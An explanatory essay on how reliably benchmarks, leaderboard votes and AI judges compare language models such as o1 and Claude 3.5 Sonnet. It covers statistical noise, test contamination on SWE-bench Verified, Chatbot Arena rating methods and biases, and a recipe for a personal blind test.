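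Once models solve some of the tasks and fail others, a hard test with 50 tasks is about as noisy as an easy one. Some people think small tests are good enough when the tasks are very hard, because a model can't solve them by guessing. Wang accepts this for something like a famous open problem, where a single success is convincing. But models usually fail such problems, and we learn little from a failure about which of two models is better.

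### Reporting the best of many results

The usual 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single comparison planned in advance. Suppose two models are equally good and a tester compares them on ten independent benchmarks. The chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the tester reports only the benchmark that showed a difference, readers can't know about the other nine.

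Rankings have the same problem, because every pair of models in a ranking is a comparison. Chandrahas reanalysed a table of nine models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, 0.8 points ahead of GPT-4o. Taken alone, if the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But nine models make 36 pairs, and after correcting for all of them, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours, including this one, were not significant. Only the averages were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired, and a paired one might well have confirmed Claude's lead.

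Selecting the best of several runs inflates a score even if the model never changes. On Cybench, with one attempt at each exercise, o1's score would have varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The best of ten such runs would be about 3.7 points (1.5 standard deviations) above the average, which is nearly as large as o1's actual lead over Claude.

Developers can do the same with different versions of a model. In 2025, a research team found that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before the launch and published only the best. The tests took place on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Messing calculated how much the best of 27 equally good variants would gain from luck. With a median of 163 votes per model, the gain would be 45 rating points, enough to overtake a close rival. With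 about 3,500 votes per model, it would shrink to 10.

### Standard errors that are too small

Many published error bars reflect only some of the noise. Messing found that several well-known benchmarks, like PaperBench, calculate theirs only from repeated runs on the same tasks, which leaves out data noise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 acknowledges that its similar method can make error bars too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat such an error bar as a minimum for the uncertainty. The original SWE-bench reported no error bars.

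The choice of scaffold adds uncertainty that neither kind of noise includes. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs covered 17 models and six scaffolds. On the public ranking, four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models had error bars that did not overlap, which suggested real differences. After Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs. The ranking therefore could not show which model in each pair was better, though the overlap does not prove that the two were equal.

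The same analysis gives a rough estimate of how much scores depend on the match between scaffold and model. This effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, after allowing for how good each scaffold and model was on average. For the gap between two models in one shared scaffold, the standard deviation is about 5 points (3.5 × √2). This is larger than o1's lead on Cybench, where the institute also used one basic design. PaperBench seems to have been an extreme case, since changing the scaffold there moved the gap between o1 and Claude by 16 points.

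Adding tasks doesn't reduce this kind of error, and it can make an error bar more misleading. In simulations by Messing, one AI model with one prompt judged the answers. A 95% range should contain the true value 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, because the range had narrowed around that one judge's results. In two applications where AI models rated texts, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

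The correction is sometimes small. On MMLU, where each question has one right answer and scoring needs no judge, four different prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and differences between prompts made up less than 3% of the total variance. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to run on until they were cut off. If Messing had counted those responses as wrong, differences between prompts would have made up 70% of the total variance.

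## Checking whether the test was in the training data

The noise calculations assume that a benchmark's questions are a sample of the questions a user might ask. That assumption fails if the benchmark's answers were in the model's training data, and adding more tasks or attempts will not fix it.

### What counts as contamination

The simplest case is exact leakage, where the training data contains a test question and its answer. Close copies, such as a translation or a paraphrase, can help a model nearly as much. Public discussion also counts as leakage if it gives the answer away. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public software, so the developers' fixes are on the web, along with the release notes that announced them and every later version of the code that includes them.

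Training a model on a benchmark's style of question is different from training it on the actual test questions. A developer can write thousands of new competition problems and train a model on those instead. The model then gets better at competition problems, and its score accurately reflects that. But the skill may be narrow, and the score is weak evidence of how well the model handles messier work.

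Some cases fall in between. A model that knows the layout of Django, a popular framework for building websites, has an advantage on the SWE-bench tasks that come from Django. It has the same advantage when it helps a programmer who uses Django, but not when it helps one whose company wrote its own framework.

A test question can also contain its own answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues of fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. For 33% of those fixes, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. This makes the test easier than it looks, but it isn't contamination, and every model gets the same help.

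### How much a leak adds

Suppose that a share c of the questions has leaked, that the model always gets those right, and that it answers the rest with its true accuracy p. Then:

score = c + (1 − c)p

With p = 0.50 and c = 0.10, the score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55, or 55%. An equally good model with no leak scores 50%, so the leak alone gives the first model a five-point lead.

If a fraction c of the test questions leaked and the model answers all of them correctly, its score rises by c(1 − p), where p is the fraction it would have answered correctly without the leak. A 10% leak adds five points to the score of a model that would otherwise be right half the time, but only one point if it would otherwise be right 90% of the time.

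A leak changes the order of two models only if it helps one more than the other. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 50% and 44%, and both answer every leaked question correctly. If the same 10% of questions leaked to both, they score 55.0% and 49.6%, so the gap shrinks a little and the order stays the same. If 12% of the questions leaked only to the weaker model, it scores 50.7% and ranks above the stronger one.

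Evidence that a benchmark is contaminated therefore doesn't by itself invalidate a comparison. o1 and the October Sonnet nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified, at about 49%. The tie would still hold if both had seen the same answers, but if 10% of the tasks had leaked to only one model and it solved all of them, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 43%.

### How researchers look for leaks

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

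The most convincing method is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a well-known set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without AI, then checked that these matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved about four problems from either set. Two language models released before the old problems were published also did about equally well on both sets.

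Among the newer models, the largest drop in score on the new problems was 8%, while GPT and Claude models lost little or nothing. The tests ran from April to July 2024, before o1 came out. The project cost about $180,000, and once the new questions are published, they can end up in training data too. An annual exam such as the Putnam supplies new questions for free, but one year's exam may be harder than the last.

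Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2023 and uses programs to produce altered versions of 100 of them. For 63 problems, the programs change only the variable names, so the answer stays the same. For the other 37, they also change the numbers. In one problem about points, the maximum coordinate changed from 2011 to 4680, and the answer changed from 10,053 to 23,398. The researchers also reworded the problems. The scores are averages over five trials.

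| | 100 original problems | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 51% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 27% |
| **o1-preview's lead over Claude** | **23 points** | **16 points** |

This is the best evidence that a leak may have helped one of the two models more than the other. Even so, if memory of the originals explains the whole change, it accounts for less than a third of o1-preview's lead. (The paper's abstract gives a much larger drop for o1-preview, 19.6 points, which doesn't fit the scores on the 100 paired problems.)

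The altered problems might be harder than the originals. Renaming a variable should make little difference, but larger numbers can make a calculation harder, and the table of scores combines the two kinds of change. Of the 21 models in the table, 18 did worse on the altered problems, which could happen either because they had seen the originals in training or because the altered versions were harder. Claude's score held steady, which suggests that the changes added little difficulty, but Claude solved only about a quarter of the problems, probably the easier ones, where new numbers may matter less.

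Altered questions can also miss part of a leak's effect on scores. When Gulati and colleagues simulated contamination by giving a model extra training, its score on the original problems rose from 23% to 80%. Its score on the altered versions also rose, from 12% to 33%, so memorising a problem helps with its variants. The 8 points that o1-preview lost could be more or less than memorisation had added to its score.

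Researchers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, or prompt the model to recite test material. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) used a version of each method on the June Sonnet and o3-mini, but not on o1. In one experiment, a model had to name the file that contained a bug, using the bug report and the project's name, without seeing any of the code. In another, it saw the lines just before a fix and had to continue them.

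| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right file: SWE-bench Verified | 60% | 68% |
| Names the right file: newer bugs in the same projects | 44% | 52% |
| Names the right file: bugs in other popular projects | 47% | 46% |
| Reproduces part of the fix word for word | 12.1% | 11.7% |

Both models did 16 points worse on newer bugs from the same projects, a drop too large to be chance. Some bug reports mention the file by name, but the pattern was much the same after Liang and colleagues removed those reports. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the models remember particular tasks. They take the low scores on other projects as a sign that the models are familiar with the 12 projects in SWE-bench. On those other projects, o3-mini's score fell more than Claude's.

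One weakness of comparisons across time is that the tasks change too. The easy bugs in an old project may already have been fixed, and its developers may have since moved or renamed files that were in the model's training data. Also, most of these newer bugs date from after the benchmark was collected, but not necessarily from after each model's training cutoff.

A model may recite a one-line fix by guessing well, and one that fails to recite a fix may still have learned from it. Even a model that recites a fix perfectly may not have needed its memory to solve the task. Claude and o3-mini recited fixes about equally often.

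### SWE-bench Verified

Many claims about coding ability rested on SWE-bench Verified, including the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic made for o1 and Claude. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on its public ranking by September 2025. More than half came from companies, and Claude models dominated the top places.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model never sees. Some must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing, to check that the fix didn't break anything else. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

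In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to stop too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaked solutions as the reasons.

To check the tests, the company had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one task's tests fail any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the task.

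The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If none of these could be passed without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked that knowledge would score about 84%. The best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure progress.

Leaks matter most on these tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6 points on the benchmark. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1.

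OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the bug report and the fix when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon a ranking that Claude models had dominated, but it found as much evidence of memorization in its own model as in the others.

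Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened SWE-bench's tests and found that about one in five fixes previously counted as correct were wrong. Some handled the case in the bug report but missed related ones.

None of this measures how many points a model gains from memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, without changing what the programs did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four recent models. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the bug reports caused almost none. On one Django bug, an agent took 37 actions to find and fix the problem in the original code and 217 to arrive at the same fix in the disguised version.

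Disguised code might be harder for anyone to work with, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks created after the release of one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. These equal scores are limited evidence. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter, which here would be only about five tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop of that size. The number of actions the model took is more persuasive, because the disguise raised it by 76% on the old tasks but by only 8% on the new ones. This suggests that the model had been relying on familiar names.

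### o1 and Claude without the leaked tasks

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both models' results directly. Its method first checks whether a model can complete distinctive parts of a project's code, as a sign that it trained on the project. It then checks whether the fix for each bug was still in the code at the model's training cutoff. If so, it counts the task as leaked. The method worked well on open models with known training data, though it misses fixes that the developers had removed or heavily rewritten by the cutoff.

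The researchers applied this to the best public entry for each model on SWE-bench Verified and on a similar set of Java tasks.

| | All tasks | Without tasks judged leaked |
|---|---|---|
| **Python: o1** | 64.6% of 500 | 55.0% of 129 |
| **Python: Claude 3.5** | 62.8% of 500 | 51.8% of 141 |
| **Java: o1** | 21.9% of 128 | 19.7% of 71 |
| **Java: Claude 3.5** | 20.3% of 128 | 13.6% of 59 |

On the Python tasks, both models' scores fell by about the same amount, and o1 stayed slightly ahead. Leaks may have inflated both scores, but there is no sign that they determined which model scored higher. The entries may have used different scaffolds, so the small gap between the models means little.

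About a third of each model's drop comes from a harder mix of tasks rather than from leaks. A larger share of the remaining tasks take a person over an hour, so the model's score would have fallen by that much even if it had kept its original success rate at every level of difficulty. The remaining tasks may differ in other ways too, since they mostly involve code that developers later changed again.

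The Java results look more like a leak that favoured one model. Both entries used the same scaffold, SWE-agent, and o1's lead grew from under 2 points to 6. But Claude solved only 8 of its remaining tasks and o1 solved 14 of its own. The standard error of the gap is about 6.5 points, which is larger than the gap.

Wu and colleagues found that removing leaked tasks lowered newer models' scores less. The original GPT-4 lost 42% of its score, while GPT-5 lost 10% and the best Claude 4 entry lost 9%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's view that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and with Liang and colleagues' finding that Claude 4 Opus reproduced part of the fix on 32% of tasks, far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under the formula, both could be true. A newer model may remember more answers but gain less from each one, because it could have solved more of those tasks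 anyway. OpenAI was also mainly concerned with the last few points near the top of the scale, where the tasks with unfair tests are.

OpenAI responded by recommending SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it found fewer and milder leaks, though it admitted that the benchmark was "not perfect". Anthropic kept using the older one. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening several SWE-bench versions for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged problems out of the headline scores. Screening is better than ignoring the problem, but readers have to rely on the developer's own checks, and if two companies remove different tasks, their scores are no longer from the same test.

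### Contamination and the users' disagreement

Contamination can easily make models score better on public tests than they perform in use. The security start-up whose founder suspected contamination tested models on private code, so the answers could not have been in their training data. If leaked answers had inflated the public scores of successive models, that alone could explain why the founder saw so little improvement. But the founder would have seen the same thing if the models' skills were narrow, or if the models had really improved but at tasks the company didn't need.

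Contamination is a much poorer explanation for why some users found o1 far better than Claude while others found the reverse. Suppose that o1 had memorised a tenth of SWE-bench Verified and Claude had memorised none of it. This would not help any programmer working on private code, so all of them would find o1 worse than its score suggested, and they would have no reason to disagree about which model was better.

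Contamination could still contribute indirectly to the disagreement. Someone who expected a lot from o1 because of an inflated score might judge it more harshly than someone who hadn't seen the score. People who try a new model on a famous puzzle or a popular beginner's project may be testing what it has memorized, unlike people who start with their own work. A model that works well with Django will also impress Django programmers more than others, but that difference comes from their tasks.

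## Judging the answers

Testing on private code keeps leaked answers out of a comparison, but someone still has to decide which model did better. A test program can often show whether a bug is fixed, but not whether a design or report is good, or which of two working programs is easier to maintain. In those cases, people vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, have another AI model grade the answers, or use both models and form an impression. These methods led to different verdicts on o1 and Claude.

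### Blind votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, collects blind votes on a very large scale. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two randomly chosen models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad, and only afterwards learns the models' names.

The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of the votes between them is:

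P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The site uses the Bradley-Terry method, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once, so it can compare two models that have rarely been matched against each other. It originally used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates the ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but not for a fixed version of an AI model. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by the research group that started the site, reports that switching to Bradley-Terry made the ratings much more stable.

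With a 50-point lead, P is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.125)), or 57%. With a 100-point lead, it is 64%. If a tie counts as half a vote for each model, and 32% of votes are ties of either kind (about the rate on Chatbot Arena), then with a 50-point lead, 41% of votes prefer the higher-rated model's answer and 27% prefer the lower-rated model's.

Suppose that many users each compare these two models on ten questions, picking a winner each time, and that each answer from the higher-rated model has a 57% chance of winning. About 22% of the users will prefer the lower-rated model more often, and another 22% will choose each model five times. The rating would be the same if 57% of users always preferred one model and 43% always preferred the other, but then the two groups would keep disagreeing however many questions they tried.

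### Where o1 and Claude stood

In early 2025, blind voters rated o1 above Claude in ordinary chat, including chat about code, but rated Claude far above o1 at building web applications. The chat results come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey of the field. The web application results come from LMArena's *WebDev Arena*, which describes a separate site for web development.

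| Blind votes | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, all questions (January 2025) | 5th | Outside the top 10 |
| Chat, coding | 2nd, with 1,361 points | 8th |
| Chat, mathematics | 1st | 10th |
| Web applications (early 2025) | 1,050 points | 1,246 points |
| Web applications, without repeated prompts | 1,036 points | 1,209 points |

The ninth model in the coding ranking had 1,317 points, so o1 led Claude there by at most 44 points, which corresponds to winning no more than 56% of votes. On web applications, Claude led by 196 points, which corresponds to winning 76%.

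Both are blind votes about code, but in chat, voters read the code and the explanation around it, while in WebDev Arena they tried out two working applications, such as a chess game or a copy of a messaging app. Every application had to fit in one file and use React, a popular tool for building web pages, so the votes mostly reflect how a page looks and whether it runs. They are weak evidence of how well a model can find a fault in a large existing program.

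The set-up may also have hurt o1 a little. The site told every model to think step by step, which OpenAI advised against for reasoning models, and required the code in a fixed format. Removing the format requirement raised o1's rating by 13 points, a small fraction of the gap. Many voters may also have just clicked on the sample prompts on the start page. LMArena removed the repeated prompts, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, and Claude still led by 173 points, enough to win 73% of votes.

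Published statements about these rankings sometimes conflict. The editor who introduced Hylak's article in January 2025 wrote that o1 was first on every LMArena leaderboard, while Stanford HAI lists it fifth overall. The editor may have been looking at the version of the rankings that adjusts for style.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To allow for this, LMSYS (2024) added four features of the answers to its model: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. In simplified form, the adjusted model is:

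log₁₀[P / (1 − P)] = d/400 + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one of these features, and each b is an estimate of how much that feature sways voters. Without the b terms, the formula is equivalent to the earlier one. The term d is the adjusted rating gap, the part of a model's success that the four features don't account for.

The adjustment tended to help Claude. It moved the June Sonnet up the ranking in August 2024. In May 2025 it moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 33rd to 13th, according to a table in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025). But o1 also did well, sharing first place in the adjusted ranking with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in late January 2025, according to the AI Code to Success blog post *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*. If that is right, long or heavily formatted answers do not explain o1's high rating.

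The adjusted ranking may not be the better one. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other left out, and a table can make a comparison easier to follow. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) compared rankings from Compar:IA, a French site of the same kind, with seven tests of ability that don't use votes, including GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree less well with all seven. Someone who dislikes padding might still prefer the adjusted ranking as a matter of taste.

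### Criticism of the ratings

New models can reach the top on few votes. o1-preview took first place in every category in September 2024 with just under 3,000 votes, and The Decoder's *Chatbot Arena OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini beat the competition* warned that such a small number could skew the result. Gaps near the top are also small. In the coding ranking of January 2025, Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 led o1 by 8 points, which corresponds to about 512 votes out of 1,000. If 12 of those voters had changed their minds, the two models would have been level. (The real ratings also depend on votes against other models, so this is only a rough guide.)

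The finding that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which analysed 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Besides the choice of the luckiest variant, the paper criticises the site for showing some developers' models to voters much more often than others', which gave those developers more information about what voters like. The researchers concluded that a few companies had been able to optimise for the ranking without necessarily making better models.

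LMArena replied that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that those who chose to submit fewer were not treated unfairly. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about access, but not to the one about inflated scores. New votes after a release should gradually correct the rating of a variant that scored well by luck, but they won't remove the effect of training a model to please voters.

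Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed that such training works. He said in an interview that Meta could easily tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick to rank first, and that the version it released had no such tuning and ranked lower. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), which quotes the interview, points out that people were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, so companies had a strong incentive to raise them.

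None of this shows that o1's or Claude's rating was inflated. A more basic problem for someone choosing between them is that Arena voters ask whatever they like and often can't check the answer. In December 2024, Google's small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was nearly tied for first place. Mowshowitz, in *AI 96 o3 but not yet for thee*, called the ranking "bizarre now" because he could think of almost no case where he would choose that model over o1, Claude and the other alternatives.

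Even the category rankings depend on a judgment voters never see, because an AI model decides which category each prompt belongs to. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the share of prompts in the "instruction following" category fell sharply when the site replaced that model in April 2025. A rating in a category could therefore change even if the model being rated and the questions people ask stayed the same.

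Arena has since become more open, publishing the full history of its rankings with and without the style adjustment for text. But the leading models are now so close that their order does little to predict which one a given user will prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI ratings between 1,481 and 1,503 in March 2026. A model with a 22-point lead over another wins 53% of the votes between them.

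### AI models as judges

Having an AI model grade answers is much cheaper than collecting votes. Arena-Hard-Auto, for example, uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, more than half of them about coding and debugging. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. Stanford HAI gives the scores from November 2024, before and after adjusting for length and formatting.

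| | No adjustment | Adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 79.3 | 82.2 |

The judge put o1-preview 5 points ahead of the October Sonnet when presentation counted and 5 points behind it when presentation didn't, though the answers were the same. Without presentation, even the June Sonnet moved slightly ahead of o1-preview. Hylak was complaining about o1 pro when he described long reports full of unrequested lists, but o1-preview seems to have written in a related style, which the judge apparently favored more than Hylak did.

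Researchers call a preference for longer answers length bias. Across the models in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper behind Arena-Hard, the correlation between a model's score and the average length of its answers was 0.36, which the style adjustment reduced to 0.19. Some of the original correlation may be legitimate, since better models may have more to say. But a model did not need long answers to score well, since the June Sonnet tied with GPT-4o at 79 points even though its answers were about a fifth shorter.

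Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Testers can deal with it by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and treating a changed verdict as a tie. People can have this bias too, but it was negligible on WebDev Arena, where the models on the left won 36.6% of votes and those on the right won 37.0%.

Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of closely related models. It is harder to measure, because a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. A tester can compare the judge's choices with people's choices on the same pairs of answers. If people choose the OpenAI answer 50% of the time and an OpenAI judge chooses it 58% of the time, the 8-point difference could be self-preference, though it could also come from length bias if OpenAI's answers are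 longer. Self-preference didn't decide the result in the two tests most relevant to o1 and Claude. GPT-4 Turbo put Claude first on Arena-Hard after the style adjustment, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, gave Claude the higher score in PaperBench's main scaffold.

Hylak had long distrusted AI judges because they often share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the answer. He found o1 promising as a judge, since it could often tell whether an answer was right with very little background, but he gave no measurements.

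The judge's instructions also matter. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each set of instructions and had people confirm that the versions meant the same thing. One version might have the judge check whether a response was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". The researchers then had one judge model rank four AI models under each version.

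| What the judge assessed | Comparisons between two wordings in which ranks changed |
|---|---|
| Correctness of answers about a text (SQuAD v2) | 43.3% |
| Quality of summaries | 40.0% |
| Dialogue in an assigned persona | 10.0% |
| Everyday dialogue | 0.0% |

On the factual task, the ranks changed in 43.3% of comparisons even though the judge had the correct answers to compare with. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, ranked anywhere from first to last. This is surprising, because the judges' individual scores were more consistent on factual questions than on open-ended ones. The four models were probably almost equally good at the factual task, so small shifts in the scores were enough to reorder them. If so, the 43.3% figure should not be a concern when comparing two models that are far apart in quality.

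The individual scores also varied a lot. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Five runs with identical instructions agreed at 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average in their main table was 0.40, while people who followed the reworded instructions agreed at 0.80. Agreement was similarly low, at 0.39, with identical instructions at a temperature of 0.7, so a tester who uses a judge at an ordinary temperature may get this much inconsistency even without rewording the instructions.

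Averaging the scores from all five wordings helps. On three sets of answers that people had also rated, the averages had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the original wording alone. Subasic and colleagues instead recommend keeping a score only when most of the wordings agree on it, which gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. But this drops the answers on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hard ones. When they filled in the missing scores with averages, the correlation was higher than with plain averaging on one set and lower on the other two. They did not test whether using the same wording five times would have worked just as well.

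### Impressions with the name visible

Most users who argued about o1 and Claude knew which model they were using. In March 2025, one commentator suggested that the October Sonnet was so popular mostly because Anthropic had given it a more appealing personality, which people mistook for intelligence. The commentator thought the same had happened with a recent GPT-4o update that users said felt much smarter. The commentator had also been impressed by an AI research tool's reports, which were pleasant to read and seemed full of insight, until finding that most of the content was poor.

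A researcher who used AI models for mathematics disagreed, arguing that a pleasant manner could not explain why Claude 3.7 was the first model to answer questions about the researcher's notes accurately, which saved days of rereading. The researcher also found that o3-pro, a later OpenAI model, was even better than Claude at writing false proofs that looked right on a quick read. The commentator replied that the claim was about first impressions of a new model, not careful use. The two largely agreed that someone who tries the same serious task on each new model is harder to fool.

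Personality may have added to people's enthusiasm for Claude, but it is a poor explanation for Claude's reputation among programmers. If personality explained most of Claude's reputation, Claude should have done best where people judged its conversation and worse where they judged its work. The results around January 2025 were closer to the opposite. Claude was outside the top ten in blind votes on chat, but won easily when people voted on finished web applications, where its personality hardly showed. It also tied with o1 on SWE-bench Verified, where a program checks the code.

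However, a model's personality may have little time to influence people in a short exchange. In late 2025, LMArena's ranking based only on longer conversations gave the October Sonnet 1,387 points and o1 1,383, with margins of error of 6 and 9 points. Claude's better standing there could mean that its manner won people over gradually, or that it was better at using corrections, as Hylak's account suggests. A tester could separate these explanations by having a third model rewrite both models' answers in the same neutral voice, checking that the content had not changed, and seeing whether people still preferred Claude's.

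A model's name may influence how people judge its answers, which blind votes can't measure. A tester could measure this by showing the same pairs of answers to three groups, one with the true names, one with the names swapped and one with no names. If people choose Claude's answer 50% of the time without names, 58% with the true names and 42% with the names swapped, then Claude's name adds 8 percentage points to an answer's share of the votes. A name could also lower people's opinion of an answer. For example, a user who expected a lot from a $200 subscription might be more easily disappointed by o1 pro.

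### A blind comparison for one person

A user can compare two models blind by putting the same question to Arena's battle mode repeatedly until those models come up, but this is slow and unsuitable for private code. With access to both models and a short script, which either model can write, one person can run a better test in an afternoon or two.

1. Collect 20 tasks from recent work before trying either model on them. For each one, write down what a good answer must do.
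2. Write one full brief per task and give it to both models in new conversations. Record the exact snapshots, the reasoning effort and any tools, and allow each model the same number of attempts.
3. Have the script save each pair of answers as "left" and "right", choosing the order at random for each task, and keep the key in a separate file. It should remove the models' names, put the text in the same plain format, and show nothing until both answers are ready, because a long wait would give o1 away.
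4. Run the code and check the facts before choosing. Record a win or a tie, with a one-line reason, and also guess which model wrote which answer.
5. A few days later, judge five of the pairs again in the opposite order, without looking at the first verdicts. If several verdicts change, the differences are too small to matter much or the criteria are too vague.
6. Open the key and count. If the guesses about the models' identities were nearly all right, the test was not really blind.

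If the two models are equally good and there are no ties, one of them will still win 15 or more of the 20 tasks about 4% of the time. A score of 15 to 5 is therefore fairly good evidence of a real preference, while 12 to 8 is not. If ties leave only 12 tasks with a winner, the equivalent score is 10 to 2.

A test this small will miss many real differences. Someone who prefers one model's answers on 70% of such tasks has only about a 42% chance of preferring them on 15 or more of the 20 tested. If the result is unclear, the user can add more tasks or choose based on price and speed.

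## Weighing user reports against controlled tests

Few people who posted about o1 and Claude had run a blind test on 20 tasks. Many reports were based on a handful of tasks, often different ones for each model. With so few tasks, chance alone can make one model look much better than the other.

### Five tasks on each model

Suppose two models are equally good and each solves 60% of a user's tasks. The user tries five tasks on one model and five different tasks on the other. The chance that a model solves exactly k of its five tasks is:

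P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ

C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of five. The formula gives 1.0% for none, 7.7% for one, 23.0% for two, 34.6% for three, 25.9% for four and 7.8% for all five.

The first model finishes exactly two ahead if the score is 2–0, 3–1, 4–2 or 5–3. The chance of that is P(2)P(0) + P(3)P(1) + P(4)P(2) + P(5)P(3) = 0.0024 + 0.0265 + 0.0597 + 0.0269 = 0.1155. The second model is just as likely to finish two ahead, so the chance of a two-task gap in either direction is 23.1%. The chances of the other gaps are calculated the same way.

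| Gap between the models | Share of users who see it |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 1 task | 41.6% |
| 2 tasks | 23.1% |
| 3 tasks | 8.3% |
| 4 or 5 tasks | 1.9% |

About 33% of users see a gap of two or more successes, and about 10% see a gap of three or more, with each model favored half the time. A user who got four successes from one model and one from the other would probably call the first far better, which would be true of those five tasks but wrong about the models in general.

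Trying both models on the same five tasks helps a lot. Suppose both models always solve two of the tasks, never solve another, and solve each of the remaining two half the time. Each model still averages 60%, but now only 12.5% of users see a gap of two tasks, and nobody sees a gap of three.

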